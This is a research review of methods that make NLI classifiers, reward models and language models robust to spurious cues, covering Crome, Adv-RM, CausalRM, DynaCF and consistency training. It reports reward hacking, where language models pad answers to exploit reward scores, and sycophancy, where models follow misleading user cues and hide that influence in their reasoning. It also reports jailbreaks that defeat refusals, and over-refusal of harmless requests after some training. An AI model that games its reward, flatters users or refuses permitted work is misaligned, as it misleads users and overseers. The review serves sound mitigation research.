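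In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first finds the two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses that best predict a label, such as "nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the premise to change the label and leaves the hypothesis untouched, so each phrase appears equally often with two different labels. This avoids one of the earlier failures, because the edits can't strengthen the link between negation and contradiction by adding a "not" to the hypothesis. Two language models must both approve every edit.

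Before training on edited pairs, a small classifier got both members of a test pair right in 63.5% of cases. Further training on the edited pairs and their originals raised this to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of fresh ordinary pairs in each round of training kept the gain and brought ordinary accuracy back to 88.4%. Román Jaimes attributes the loss to forgetting. The mix of labels may also have contributed, since no edit aimed for a neutral answer and neutral pairs made up only a sixth of the edited set. All the edited test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the experiment repeats the success of Kaushik and colleagues on the kind of edits seen in training but does not include the comparison on new text that Huang and colleagues made.

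*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, reports less encouraging results. Three language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edited texts in six languages. On language inference, their edits changed a BERT classifier's prediction in only 34% to 51% of cases. On topic classification the figure was 73% to 92%, but many of those edits had not changed the true topic, so they entered the training set with wrong labels. The models sometimes returned the text unedited or contradicted themselves, and they often just inserted a "not", which had also caused trouble when human editors did it.

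Wang and colleagues then added the edits to a training set covering all six languages. Accuracy on language inference rose by 1.2 to 2.4 points in English and fell by 1.3 to 3.8 points in Swahili. They conclude that such augmentation "does not reliably improve model performance or robustness". Removing unedited texts and those in the wrong language helped overall, which suggests that part of the problem is the quality of the edits rather than their variety. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model revises its edits repeatedly in response to feedback. Higher success rates at changing the label generally came with larger changes to the text, which make it less certain that the misleading features stayed the same.

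Better editors have therefore made label-changing data easier to produce, but these studies don't show that greater variety has removed the earlier failures. A convincing test would be to train one model on varied edits and another on the same number of ordinary examples, then compare them on text from new sources and on types of edit missing from the training set. Román Jaimes did not include a classifier trained further on ordinary pairs alone, and Wang and colleagues used edited training sets that were larger than the ordinary ones.

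## Reward models trained on edited and on adversarial answers

Film reviews can be labeled positive or negative, but a language model's answers to questions have no such fixed labels, so developers ask people, or another language model, which of two answers is better. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and then use the scores to train a language model or select among its outputs. A misleading cue can do more harm in a reward model than in a review classifier, because a language model trained on the scores learns to produce the cue.

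### Learning a score from pairs of answers

Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(1 beats 2) = σ(s₁ − s₂).

Training minimises −log σ(s_w − s_l), where s_w is the winner's score and s_l is the loser's. If the winner scores two points higher, the predicted probability that it wins is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Using any feature that helps predict the winner lowers the loss, whether or not that feature made the answer better. Pairwise reward models read both answers together and pick one, without scoring each separately.

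Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of comparisons because thorough answers tend to be long. A reward model that used only length would give the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 points. The bonus is useful as long as the answers come from the same source as the training pairs. But developers then train a language model to raise its score from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and the language model can gain the 0.62 points by padding any answer. In causal terms, this training sets the length regardless of how thorough the answer is, so length no longer indicates thoroughness. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can also happen with bullet points or an agreeable tone.

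Selection alone can have the same effect. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. If 2% of answers have a flaw that makes the reward model badly overrate them, the chance that at least one answer has the flaw is 8% with 4 answers and 48% with 32.

A reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers is a poor guide to how well it will work when a language model is trained against it. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems against several reward models. An ordinary reward model picked the better of two solutions 67.9% of the time, and InfoRM, which compresses its internal representation, did so 66.1% of the time. Training against the ordinary reward model raised the share of problems the language model solved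 from 66.9% to 67.8%. Training against InfoRM lowered it to 48.0%, because the language model often left its solutions unfinished.

### Changing one quality of an answer

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a training method from Google DeepMind. Its causal graph divides an answer's attributes into two groups. Causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, determine how good the answer is for a given question. The rest, such as length and formatting, are spurious. Because there may be many spurious attributes, most of them unknown, Crome uses a language model to list the causal ones instead.

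1. Name the qualities. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, reads a question with its two answers and lists five qualities that matter for it, along with elements that would raise or lower each one.
2. Change one quality. The same model rewrites the preferred answer to make it worse on one quality, or the rejected answer to make it better, and tries to leave everything else alone. The better version wins the new pair. A separate prompt checks each edit.
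3. Move pairs to an unrelated question. Two answers about global warming might be attached to a question about cooking, for example. Neither is any use there, so the label is a tie.
4. Filter. A reward model trained only on the original pairs predicts each new label, and a pair stays only if the prediction is off by more than 0.2. A pair on which this model already gives the right winner a probability of 0.9 drops out, while one at 0.6 stays.
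5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the remaining new ones, about 3.5 times as many as the original 60,000.

Like adversarial augmentation, the filter favours examples that a model gets wrong. But it makes one pass against a fixed model and selects only from existing edits.

The loss has a part for each kind of pair. Original and quality-edited pairs use the ordinary preference loss. For a tie with score difference Δ, the loss is

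−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This term is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. The paper's printed formula has an extra minus sign on this term, which taken literally would encourage unequal scores. The first part teaches the model to detect a change in quality, as label-changing edits did for film reviews, and the second is a form of invariance-based training.

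Crome never deliberately edits a spurious attribute, for example by requesting a longer version of the same answer or one with more bullet points. The training data still contains differences in length, because the original answers differ in length and because changing an answer's quality often changes its length too. The pairs labeled as ties are meant to teach the model that such differences alone should not affect the reward.

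An example in the paper shows how hard the two groups can be to separate. A user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, and the language model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the qualities that matter. Format is a reasonable choice for a request like this, but the paper elsewhere names formatting and length as spurious. The edit meant to reduce clarity removed the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat. This also made the answer shorter and less complete, yet the edit passed the check.

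### Accuracy on new questions and new wordings

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM ("robust reward model"), an augmentation method that Tianqi Liu, Wei Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2024. RRM creates new pairs by recombining existing answers. It labels an answer to the question as better than an answer to a different question, and labels two answers to other questions as a tie. RRM therefore includes ties similar to Crome's, but no edited answers.

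The table shows results for pairwise models built on Gemma-2-9B, a small open language model. The first column shows results on held-out pairs from the training collection. RewardBench is a public test with 2,985 questions about chat, safety and reasoning. The last column shows accuracy on RewardBench after changes such as paraphrasing, typing errors and translation into Spanish and back. Crome's training data contained no edits of these kinds.

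| Training | In distribution | RewardBench | Reworded RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.55% | 81.22% | 59.97% |
| RRM | 75.20% | 82.54% | 64.68% |
| Crome | 74.02% | 87.84% | 72.71% |

Crome did better than the other two on 21 of the 23 kinds of rewording, but its in-distribution accuracy was about half a point lower than with ordinary training. Much of the improvement on reworded questions reflects higher accuracy in general. By the paper's measure, rewording reduced accuracy by 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM, so the difference in robustness itself is small.

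The average also leaves out the cases where Crome was less accurate than RRM. Srivastava and colleagues trained six versions of each method, using three base models and both types of reward model. The table gives Crome's accuracy minus RRM's, in percentage points.

| Base model and type | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | +5.3 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +12.4 | +7.1 |
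| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | +2.0 | −0.9 | −3.3 | +10.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | +1.1 | −0.8 | −3.1 | +7.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | +2.6 | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.5 | +6.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | +4.5 | −2.0 | +6.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | +5.5 | −2.2 | +4.3 | +9.9 | +10.0 |

Crome was less accurate than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six versions and on hard chat in three. Safety accounts for a large part of Crome's average gain, and RRM may be a weak baseline there because it trains the model to mark down answers that seem to belong to another question. A good reply to a harmful request is often a refusal, which has little to do with the request's topic.

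An ablation tested whether the ties were needed. The variant with quality edits and no ties did worst. Ties on unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average. Another kind of tie worked best on the reworded questions. To make these ties, the language model rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the losing answer's original style, and the two count as equal.

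Part of Crome's advantage may come from the knowledge of the language model that writes the edits. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, a weaker open model, Crome's accuracy was 85.15% on RewardBench and 67.90% on the reworded version. It still beat RRM, but its lead fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on the reworded version. Crome improved on 18 kinds of rewording instead of 21, and it fell behind RRM on hard chat. The researchers conclude that the method contributes more than the editor's knowledge does. A better test would include a control group, such as an equal number of ordinary pairs labelled by the same language model. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison, using unedited sentence pairs, and the apparent benefit of editing disappeared.

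In a best-of-N test, Crome and RRM each picked the best of 32 answers, and GPT-4 compared their picks. It preferred Crome's in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with the rest tied. GPT-4 was instructed to judge content and disregard style and length where possible, so it applied much the same definition of quality as Crome. In a safety test with 2 candidate answers, the selected answer to a harmful request was itself harmful in 32% to 33% of cases for all three reward models. With 32 candidates, the share rose less for Crome (to 39.4%) than for RRM (41.7%) or ordinary training (42.1%). Srivastava and colleagues did not train a language model against Crome's scores, which would put far more pressure on the reward model than picking from 32 answers.

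### What the theorem assumes

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that quality edits can lead a model to the right attributes without anyone naming the wrong ones. In their simplified setting, every attribute is either +1 or −1, and the true reward is a sum of weighted causal attributes and products of two of them. The reward model may also use spurious attributes and their products. Each edit reverses exactly one causal attribute, and training picks the smallest weights that fit the resulting changes in reward. For k causal attributes, ℓ spurious ones and m edited pairs, the error in the weights is at most proportional to

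4/k + √(8 · log(k + ℓ) / m).

The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm. With five causal attributes, increasing the spurious ones from 100 to 10,000 requires about twice as many edited pairs to keep the second term the same.

The proof depends on the premise that no spurious attribute is an effect of a causal one. A small case shows why. Let C be completeness and S length, and suppose the true reward is simply C. The model's score is

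a·C + b·S + g·C·S.

An edit that makes an incomplete answer complete raises the true reward by 2. If the edit leaves the length unchanged, the model's score rises by 2a + 2gS. This rise must equal 2 for both short and long answers, so a must be 1 and g must be 0. The term b·S cancels out of the difference, so these edits don't determine b. Choosing the smallest weights sets b to 0, and the model then scores only completeness.

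But completing an answer usually makes it longer. If S changes from −1 to +1 together with C, the score rises by 2a + 2b, and any weights with a + b = 1 fit the edited pairs perfectly. For example, a model with a = 0 and b = 1 makes no errors on these pairs, even though it scores only length.

Ties on an unrelated question help only partly. Both answers are useless there, so C is −1 for each, and a tie between a short answer and a long one requires b = g. The weights a = 0, b = 1 and g = 1 still satisfy every condition, and they give a score of S·(1 + C), which is zero for any useless answer but depends entirely on length for a complete one. The theorem's preference for small weights would now rule out these weights, but training a neural network doesn't minimise the weights on named attributes. A tie between two equally complete answers of different lengths would rule them out directly.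 The content-matched ties in the ablation are close to this kind, which may be why they worked best on reworded questions.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the premise can fail, for example when length changes with clarity. They introduced the ties partly for this reason. The theorem covers only the edits without ties, the variant that performed worst.

The constants in the proof weaken the guarantee further. With only five attributes, the bound allows an error more than four times the combined size of the true weights, so a model that gave every attribute a weight of zero would meet it.

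### Adversarial answers

Adversarial augmentation starts from the reward model's mistakes, whereas Crome relies on a language model's idea of what makes an answer good. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method developed at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech. A second language model learns by trial and error to write answers that the reward model overrates, and these answers become new training examples for the reward model.

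The idea is the same as in the min-max objective for images, except that the adversary writes a whole new answer instead of slightly changing an existing input. An image of a cow still shows a cow after a tiny change to its pixels, so its label is known, but a new answer could be excellent. Adv-RM therefore uses a second reward model as a check. The adversary gets the highest reward for answers that the first model scores above average and the second scores very low. The method assumes that such answers are bad and pairs each with an ordinary answer that scored above average, labeling the ordinary answer as the better one.

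Bukharin and colleagues tested the assumption in a simulation where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. Disagreement between the two smaller models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative one for answers written by the adversary (−0.70). Extreme disagreement is thus a useful warning, though slight disagreement is not. The search will miss any error that both reward models share. In a separate test on three leading public reward models, human judges agreed that the adversary's answer was worse than the ordinary one in 79% to 100% of cases.

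In each round, the researchers added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and ran the search again against it. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded, and further rounds helped little. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final language model worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversary's answers are too similar and that the reward model overfits to them, as happened with narrow edits to sentences.

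To measure exploitation, the researchers trained language models against each reward model and had other models judge the answers during training. With an ordinary reward model, the judged quality rose at first and then fell as the language model learned to exploit the scores. With Adv-RM, quality kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many training steps. The best quality reached was only slightly higher in the simulation, so the main benefit is that developers can train for longer before exploitation lowers quality. Training a language model against the reward model tests unseen manipulations better than repeating the adversary's search does, because the language model can find exploits of its own.

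Adv-RM had little effect on ordinary accuracy, scoring 83.99% on RewardBench compared with 83.29% for ordinary training. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on hard chat and 1.3 on reasoning, and fell by 1.1 on chat and 0.3 on safety. There is no sign of the large losses that adversarial training caused on ImageNet. However, Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to decide when to stop training their reward models, and they don't report accuracy on held-out pairs from the training collection. The whole process took 672 hours of processor time, three times as much as ordinary training.

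RRM, trained on the same data, was a strong competitor, but training against it was less stable. Bukharin and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial answers are more useful than randomly chosen ones, and note that the two methods could be combined.

### Penalties for a named attribute

If developers already suspect that a reward model relies on a particular attribute, a penalty can discourage it from doing so without training on any new answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) does this for length, agreement with the user, and two other kinds of bias. The penalty is based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For length, it compares groups of shorter and longer answers and pushes the model to treat the groups alike.

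The paper tests two forms of the penalty. The unconditional form compares all answers, while the conditional form compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones. The difference matters when the attribute is actually related to quality. Suppose 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones are the better of their pair. A perfect reward model that gave 1 to every better answer and 0 to every worse one would average 0.6 on long answers and 0.4 on short ones. The unconditional penalty would penalize this gap and push the model away from the correct scores. The conditional penalty would be zero, since all better answers score 1 and all worse ones score 0, whatever their length.

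Either way, the penalty compares different answers that happen to differ in length, so it needs no editor, unlike a same-output penalty, which compares two versions of one answer. But it works only for attributes that someone has named and can measure, and the statistical association it removes may differ from the effect of changing the attribute.

### Separating the useful part of the representation

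Yang and colleagues designed their method, CausalRM, to work without a named attribute. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, much as CausalDiff did for images, and uses only the first part to compute the score. A small network is trained to predict people's preferences from the second part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. Another term in the loss trains the two parts to reconstruct the original representation together, and two more limit how much information each part can carry.

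They tested it on a planted cue, a stock opening phrase. In training, the phrase appeared on 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test, it appeared on 30% of both. The table compares accuracy in this test with that of the same kind of model trained and tested without the phrase. The last two methods were given information about the phrase. ODIN is an earlier method that scores a known cue separately.

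| Reward model | Without the phrase | With the planted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |
| ODIN, told about the phrase | – | 66.7% |
| Independence penalty, told about the phrase | – | 67.1% |

On mathematics, with length as the named attribute, the penalty raised accuracy from 67.9% to 69.3% in distribution and from 83.0% to 83.6% on other collections. CausalRM reached 70.1% and 85.6%, and its scores varied least with length.

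It is less clear why the method works. The phrase predicts preferences in the training data, so the term that removes predictive information from the second part should, if anything, push the phrase into the first part, where it can affect the score. The limits on information may matter more. Accuracy with the planted phrase fell from 70.6% to 67.3% without the adversarial network, but to 46.0% without the two limits. Yang and colleagues prove that the useful part can be recovered in principle, but the proof assumes data from several environments and a representation that does not depend on the environment, and the training loss doesn't enforce that independence.

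They also ran one real intervention, replacing only the final answer in each mathematical solution to make a correct answer wrong or a wrong one correct. Making the answer wrong lowered the score in 86.1% of cases for CausalRM, but only 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. They did not run a matching test that changed only the length, so the evidence on length comes from comparing different solutions.

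### Rewarding answers that fit the question

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the question from the answer alone. Each question in the decoder's training set has four answers by different authors. The question's intent is most of what the four answers share, while padding and flattery vary between them and should average out. A low reconstruction error then means the answer fits the question.

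In 87.7% of cases, the decoder gave the original answer a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite. It gave the preferred answer a lower error than the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance, so it measures something quite different from overall quality. During reward model training, the loss adds the difference in error to the difference in score, which gives more influence to pairs in which the preferred answer also fits the question better.

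On RewardBench, with Gemma-2-9B, ordinary training averaged 83.1% over the four categories, RRM 84.4% and the new method 85.4%. Lu and colleagues report the new method's score with the best-performing weight on its extra term, which may slightly overstate its advantage. When they lengthened answers and then shortened them again, the ordinary model scored 24.6% on telling the versions apart and the new one scored 48.0%. A score of 50% would mean that length made no difference.

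Safety was the weak point, as one might expect from a method that favours answers close to the question. Accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even though the researchers switched the extra term off for about 7% of the pairs to protect refusals. RRM, trained on the same data, fell to 81.0%, which supports the suspicion that part of Crome's large lead over RRM on safety comes from a weakness in RRM.

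### Surface edits as a test during training

The most direct use of a simulated intervention would be to edit the surface of an answer and label the original and edited versions a tie. Srivastava and colleagues tried this with paraphrases, which helped less on RewardBench than their other ties. They warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by never training on the edited answers and using them only to identify training pairs that are likely to teach the reward model the wrong lesson.

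Simple rules change the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred answer. The current reward model then scores the edited version against the same rejected answer. If its lead changes a lot, or turns into a deficit, the pair gets less weight:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity).

The sensitivity is the average change in the lead, plus an extra amount for each reversal. If an answer leads by 1.0 points and two edited versions lead by 0.8 and 0.6, the average change is 0.3 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If one edited version instead leads by 0.2 and the other trails by 0.2, the average change is 1.0 even before the extra amount for the reversal, so the weight drops to the minimum. A faulty edit can therefore give a good example too little weight, but it can't put a wrong label into the training set.

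With Qwen3-4B as the base model, accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues are less reliable, rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. On the easy part, accuracy barely changed, at 91.1% compared with 91.3%. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the hard part rose from 49.8% to 54.4%.

Calculating the weights once, before training, lowered overall accuracy from 69.0% to 66.4%, while recalculating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. An untrained reward model has not learned which cues to rely on, so its reactions to the edits are a poor predictor of which pairs will cause trouble later. Crome's filter also uses fixed predictions, but they come from a reward model already trained on the original pairs.

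### Which results can be compared

Each of these papers compares its method with ordinary training on the same pairs, but they rarely test one another's methods.

| Method | Training pairs | Rivals trained on the same pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | UltraFeedback | Ordinary, RRM | Yes |
| Adv-RM | HelpSteer2 | Ordinary, averaged reward models, RRM | Yes, against ordinary only |
| Causal decomposition | 70,000 pairs from a public mixture | Ordinary, RRM | Yes |
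| DynaCF | HelpSteer3 | Ordinary | Yes |
| CausalRM | Mathematics and dialogue collections | Ordinary, InfoRM, GoalRM, ODIN, independence penalty | No |

RewardBench scores alone are not enough to rank DynaCF and Crome. DynaCF's best score, 87.5%, is almost the same as Crome's 87.8%, but DynaCF started from a newer base model that reached 86.9% with ordinary training. DynaCF therefore added 0.6 points, compared with 6.6 for Crome.

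Crome and causal decomposition can be roughly compared through RRM, because both papers test it on Bradley–Terry models built on Gemma-2-9B. On these models, Crome beat RRM by 2.0 points and causal decomposition beat it by 1.0. Even this comparison is shaky, because RRM improved on ordinary training by 4.3 points in one paper and 1.3 in the other. The papers used different training data, and Lu and colleagues had to replace RRM's tie loss with a squared difference in scores to fit it into their setup.

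## Language models trained to ignore a misleading cue in the prompt

A reward model that favours agreeable answers can make a language model more sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users even when they are wrong. Developers can also address this in the language model itself through consistency training. They insert a misleading cue into a prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and train the model to respond as it would have without the cue. The cue is the manipulation variable and can be any text that suggests an answer without giving evidence for it.

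Adding a misleading cue to a prompt is a more exact intervention than most of the earlier ones. A cow pasted into a new photo keeps the lighting of the original, but a prompt with an added sentence is identical to what the model would receive if a user had typed that sentence. The training label is still approximate, because consistency training usually has no answer key and so uses as its target the model's own answer to the clean prompt, which may be wrong.

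Language models still commonly follow misleading cues. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tests models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on questions they answer correctly without a cue. Even after being trained as assistants, the models followed all four kinds of cue tested, at rates from 4% to 98%.

### Copying the answer given without the cue

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the simplest version of the method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to reason step by step before answering multiple-choice questions. When a prompt suggested a wrong option, GPT-3.5 often produced an argument for that option and almost never mentioned the suggestion, so someone reading the argument could not tell what had prompted it.

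Bias-augmented consistency training has four steps:

1. Give the model a question without a cue, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Pick one of the answer options at random and add a sentence suggesting that it is correct.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the saved response when it receives the altered prompt.
4. Mix in an equal number of ordinary instructions with the model's own responses, so that it doesn't get worse at following instructions.

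Chua and colleagues used 10,000 altered prompts, half with written reasoning and half with only an answer. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, and the researchers varied where the suggestion appeared in the prompt.

The suggestion in the second step is chosen at random so that the model doesn't learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. Suppose the model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. If every suggestion were wrong, it would match the model's own answer in only 0.20 / 3, or 6.7%, of the examples. The model could then learn to avoid the suggested answer instead of ignoring the suggestion. With a random suggestion, the match rate is 25%, as expected by chance, so avoiding the suggested answer doesn't help. Chua and colleagues wanted the model's reasoning to be "uncorrelated from the bias, not anti-correlated".

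The method is a form of invariance-based training with a fixed target, the responses saved from the model before training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe sycophancy as a failure of invariance and point out that requiring only consistency has trivial solutions. A model that answered A to every question would give the same answers with and without the cue, but it would not match the saved responses.

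Fine-tuning a model on its own responses can change its behaviour even without a cue. Chua and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of GPT-3.5, the self-training control, on clean prompts paired with the model's responses to them. Any difference between the two copies should be due to the cue.

### Eight cues left out of training

The training prompts contained only one kind of cue, the suggested answer. Chua and colleagues then tested the model with that cue and eight others, on question sets they had not used in training. Their main measure is how much more often the model picks a particular wrong option when a cue points to it. GPT-3.5 picked the suggested wrong option 35.5% of the time, and 12.5% of the time without the suggestion, so the cue's effect was 23 percentage points. For two of the cues, "Are you sure?" and answer order, the measure is how often the model changes its answer.

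| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Self-training control | Consistency training | Fall from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 | 86% |
| Same question shown earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | 71% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 | 66% |
| Black square marks the right option in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 | 59% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 58% |
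| Examples in which good bets always paid off | 34 | 33 | 25 | 27% |
| Wrong answer already placed in the model's own turn | 33 | 32 | 25 | 26% |
| Planted argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 11% |
| Order of two answers to be compared | 51 | 48 | 49 | 5% |
| Average of the eight unseen cues | 43 | 38 | 27 | 37% |

The average fall of 37% for unseen cues is partly due to self-training, which lowered the average by 12% even when the model was shown no cue. The benefit also varied widely, with no obvious pattern. Training against a user's suggestion helped a lot with black squares, which involve no opinion, but much less with a wrong answer in the model's own turn, which is more like a suggestion.

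Chua and colleagues offer explanations for the two weakest results, which were on planted arguments and answer order. A planted argument contains flawed reasoning that the model can copy, whereas most of the other cues only draw it towards an option. Answer order adds no text for the model to ignore. It is also hard to train on, because the method needs a clean prompt without the cue, and any prompt with two answers has to put them in some order.

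Much of the transfer depended on varying the wording of the suggestion. When the researchers used a single version, the average effect of the unseen cues fell by only about 20%, not much more than the 12% for self-training alone. Joshi and He, who used edited sentences, similarly found that accuracy on new text rose with the number of types of edit. The training also did not make GPT-3.5 more consistent in general. Its answers to ten paraphrases of the same question varied slightly more after either kind of training.

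Consistency training slightly reduced accuracy on prompts without a cue. GPT-3.5 scored 62.9% before training, 61.5% after consistency training and 61.1% after self-training, the control, so the cue was not responsible for the loss. Accuracy fell more on tasks where the model must go along with something that looks like a mistake, such as copying a text word for word, including its errors. On these tasks it fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to ignore instructions that merely seemed misleading.

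The method also reduced errors that a human grader might miss. Chua and colleagues rated the reasoning on a sample of exam questions and counted the responses that argued coherently for the cued wrong answer. These made up 27.2% of responses from GPT-3.5, 21.9% from the control and 15.1% from the model given consistency training. Rewarding a model for arguments that look sound could reinforce such errors, but consistency training doesn't require anyone to judge the argument.

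### Matching the model's internal activations

A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind asked whether it would work better to match what happens inside the model. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared output matching with a new method, activation consistency training. A language model represents each token, or piece of text, as a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. The new method trains these activations on the prompt with the cue to be close to those on the clean prompt:

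average over layers and positions of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖².

Here h₀ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. The two prompts have different lengths, so the loss compares only the final tokens they share, which excludes the cue and everything before it. Comparing all positions made training unstable.

Before training any models, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by replacing a model's activations on a prompt containing the misleading cue with its activations on the same prompt without the cue. With this replacement, the small model Gemma 2 2B resisted wrong suggestions 86% of the time, compared with 49% without it. When they replaced the activations at only one layer, the model resisted 65% of the time. Activation training tries to change the weights so that the model produces the clean prompt's activations even when the cue is present.

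The researchers also studied jailbreaks, prompts that use a framing such as role play to stop the model from refusing a harmful request. The clean prompt is the plain request, and the target is the model's refusal. They trained models against sycophancy and jailbreaks in separate runs. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's largest model in the study. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The last column covers harmless requests that look harmful.

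| Training | Resists a wrong suggestion | MMLU | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Matched outputs | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Matched activations | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| Answers from an older model | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |

Both methods raised resistance to sycophancy by roughly 10 to 15 points on the four smaller Gemma models, but activation matching made hardly any difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irpan and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods reduce sycophancy equally well is therefore fair only for the Gemma models. Output matching was far more effective than activation matching against jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse a quarter of the harmless requests. The jailbreak training set contained only requests that the model should refuse, and Irpan and colleagues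 expect that adding harmless ones would reduce these mistaken refusals. Their jailbreak tests mix kinds of attack from the training set with new ones, so there is no separate score for the new kinds.

The last row of the table shows why the target should come from the model itself. For sycophancy, the older answers came from GPT-3.5, and training Gemini on them lowered its exam score by 24 points. For jailbreaks, the older answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation, and the model trained on them answered more harmless requests than the one trained on its own responses. Older answers therefore seem to seriously degrade a model mainly when they come from a much weaker one.

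The two methods change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to match outputs, its activations on the two prompts moved further apart. Training it to match activations hardly reduced the output loss. Combining the two methods on Gemini gave about the same jailbreak results as output matching alone.

### Training on the model's current answers

Both methods take their targets from the model as it was before training. With output matching, the model also learns from complete responses that it didn't generate under the cue's influence, so it isn't trained to recover when it later begins a response with "The user says they are confident that it's D".

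Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model respond to the cued prompt during training and correct it on what it actually writes. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives the clean prompt. It writes nothing and only assigns a probability to each token in the response of the model in training, the student. For token y_t, the difference is

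δ_t = log P_student(y_t | prompt with cue, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(y_t | clean prompt, earlier tokens).

Training lowers the average of this difference over the student's own responses, which is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a response is a single letter. On the clean prompt, the teacher assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. When the prompt includes a cue for B, the student assigns 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. The difference is ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 when the student writes B and ln(0.4/0.9) = −0.81 when it writes A. The average is therefore 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75. It reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

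Han and colleagues trained three open models on about 14,000 pairs of sycophancy prompts and tested them on new questions. Before this training, the models picked the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. Offline training, the paper's version of output matching with saved responses, lowered this to 11.2%, and on-policy training lowered it to 8.1%. The models would have picked the same option about 5.7% of the time without any suggestion, so the effect of the suggestion fell from 9.7 percentage points to 5.5 with offline training and 2.4 with on-policy training. The test used the same general kind of cue as the training, a stated opinion about the answer, so these figures measure robustness to a kind of manipulation the models had already seen.

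Offline training also weakened the models' other abilities. After offline sycophancy training, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, lost 15 to 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, but with on-policy training it stayed within about seven points of its original scores. Part of the gap may reflect a weak baseline, because Han and colleagues describe offline training on only the cued prompts and saved responses, while Chua and colleagues had mixed in ordinary instructions to protect such abilities.

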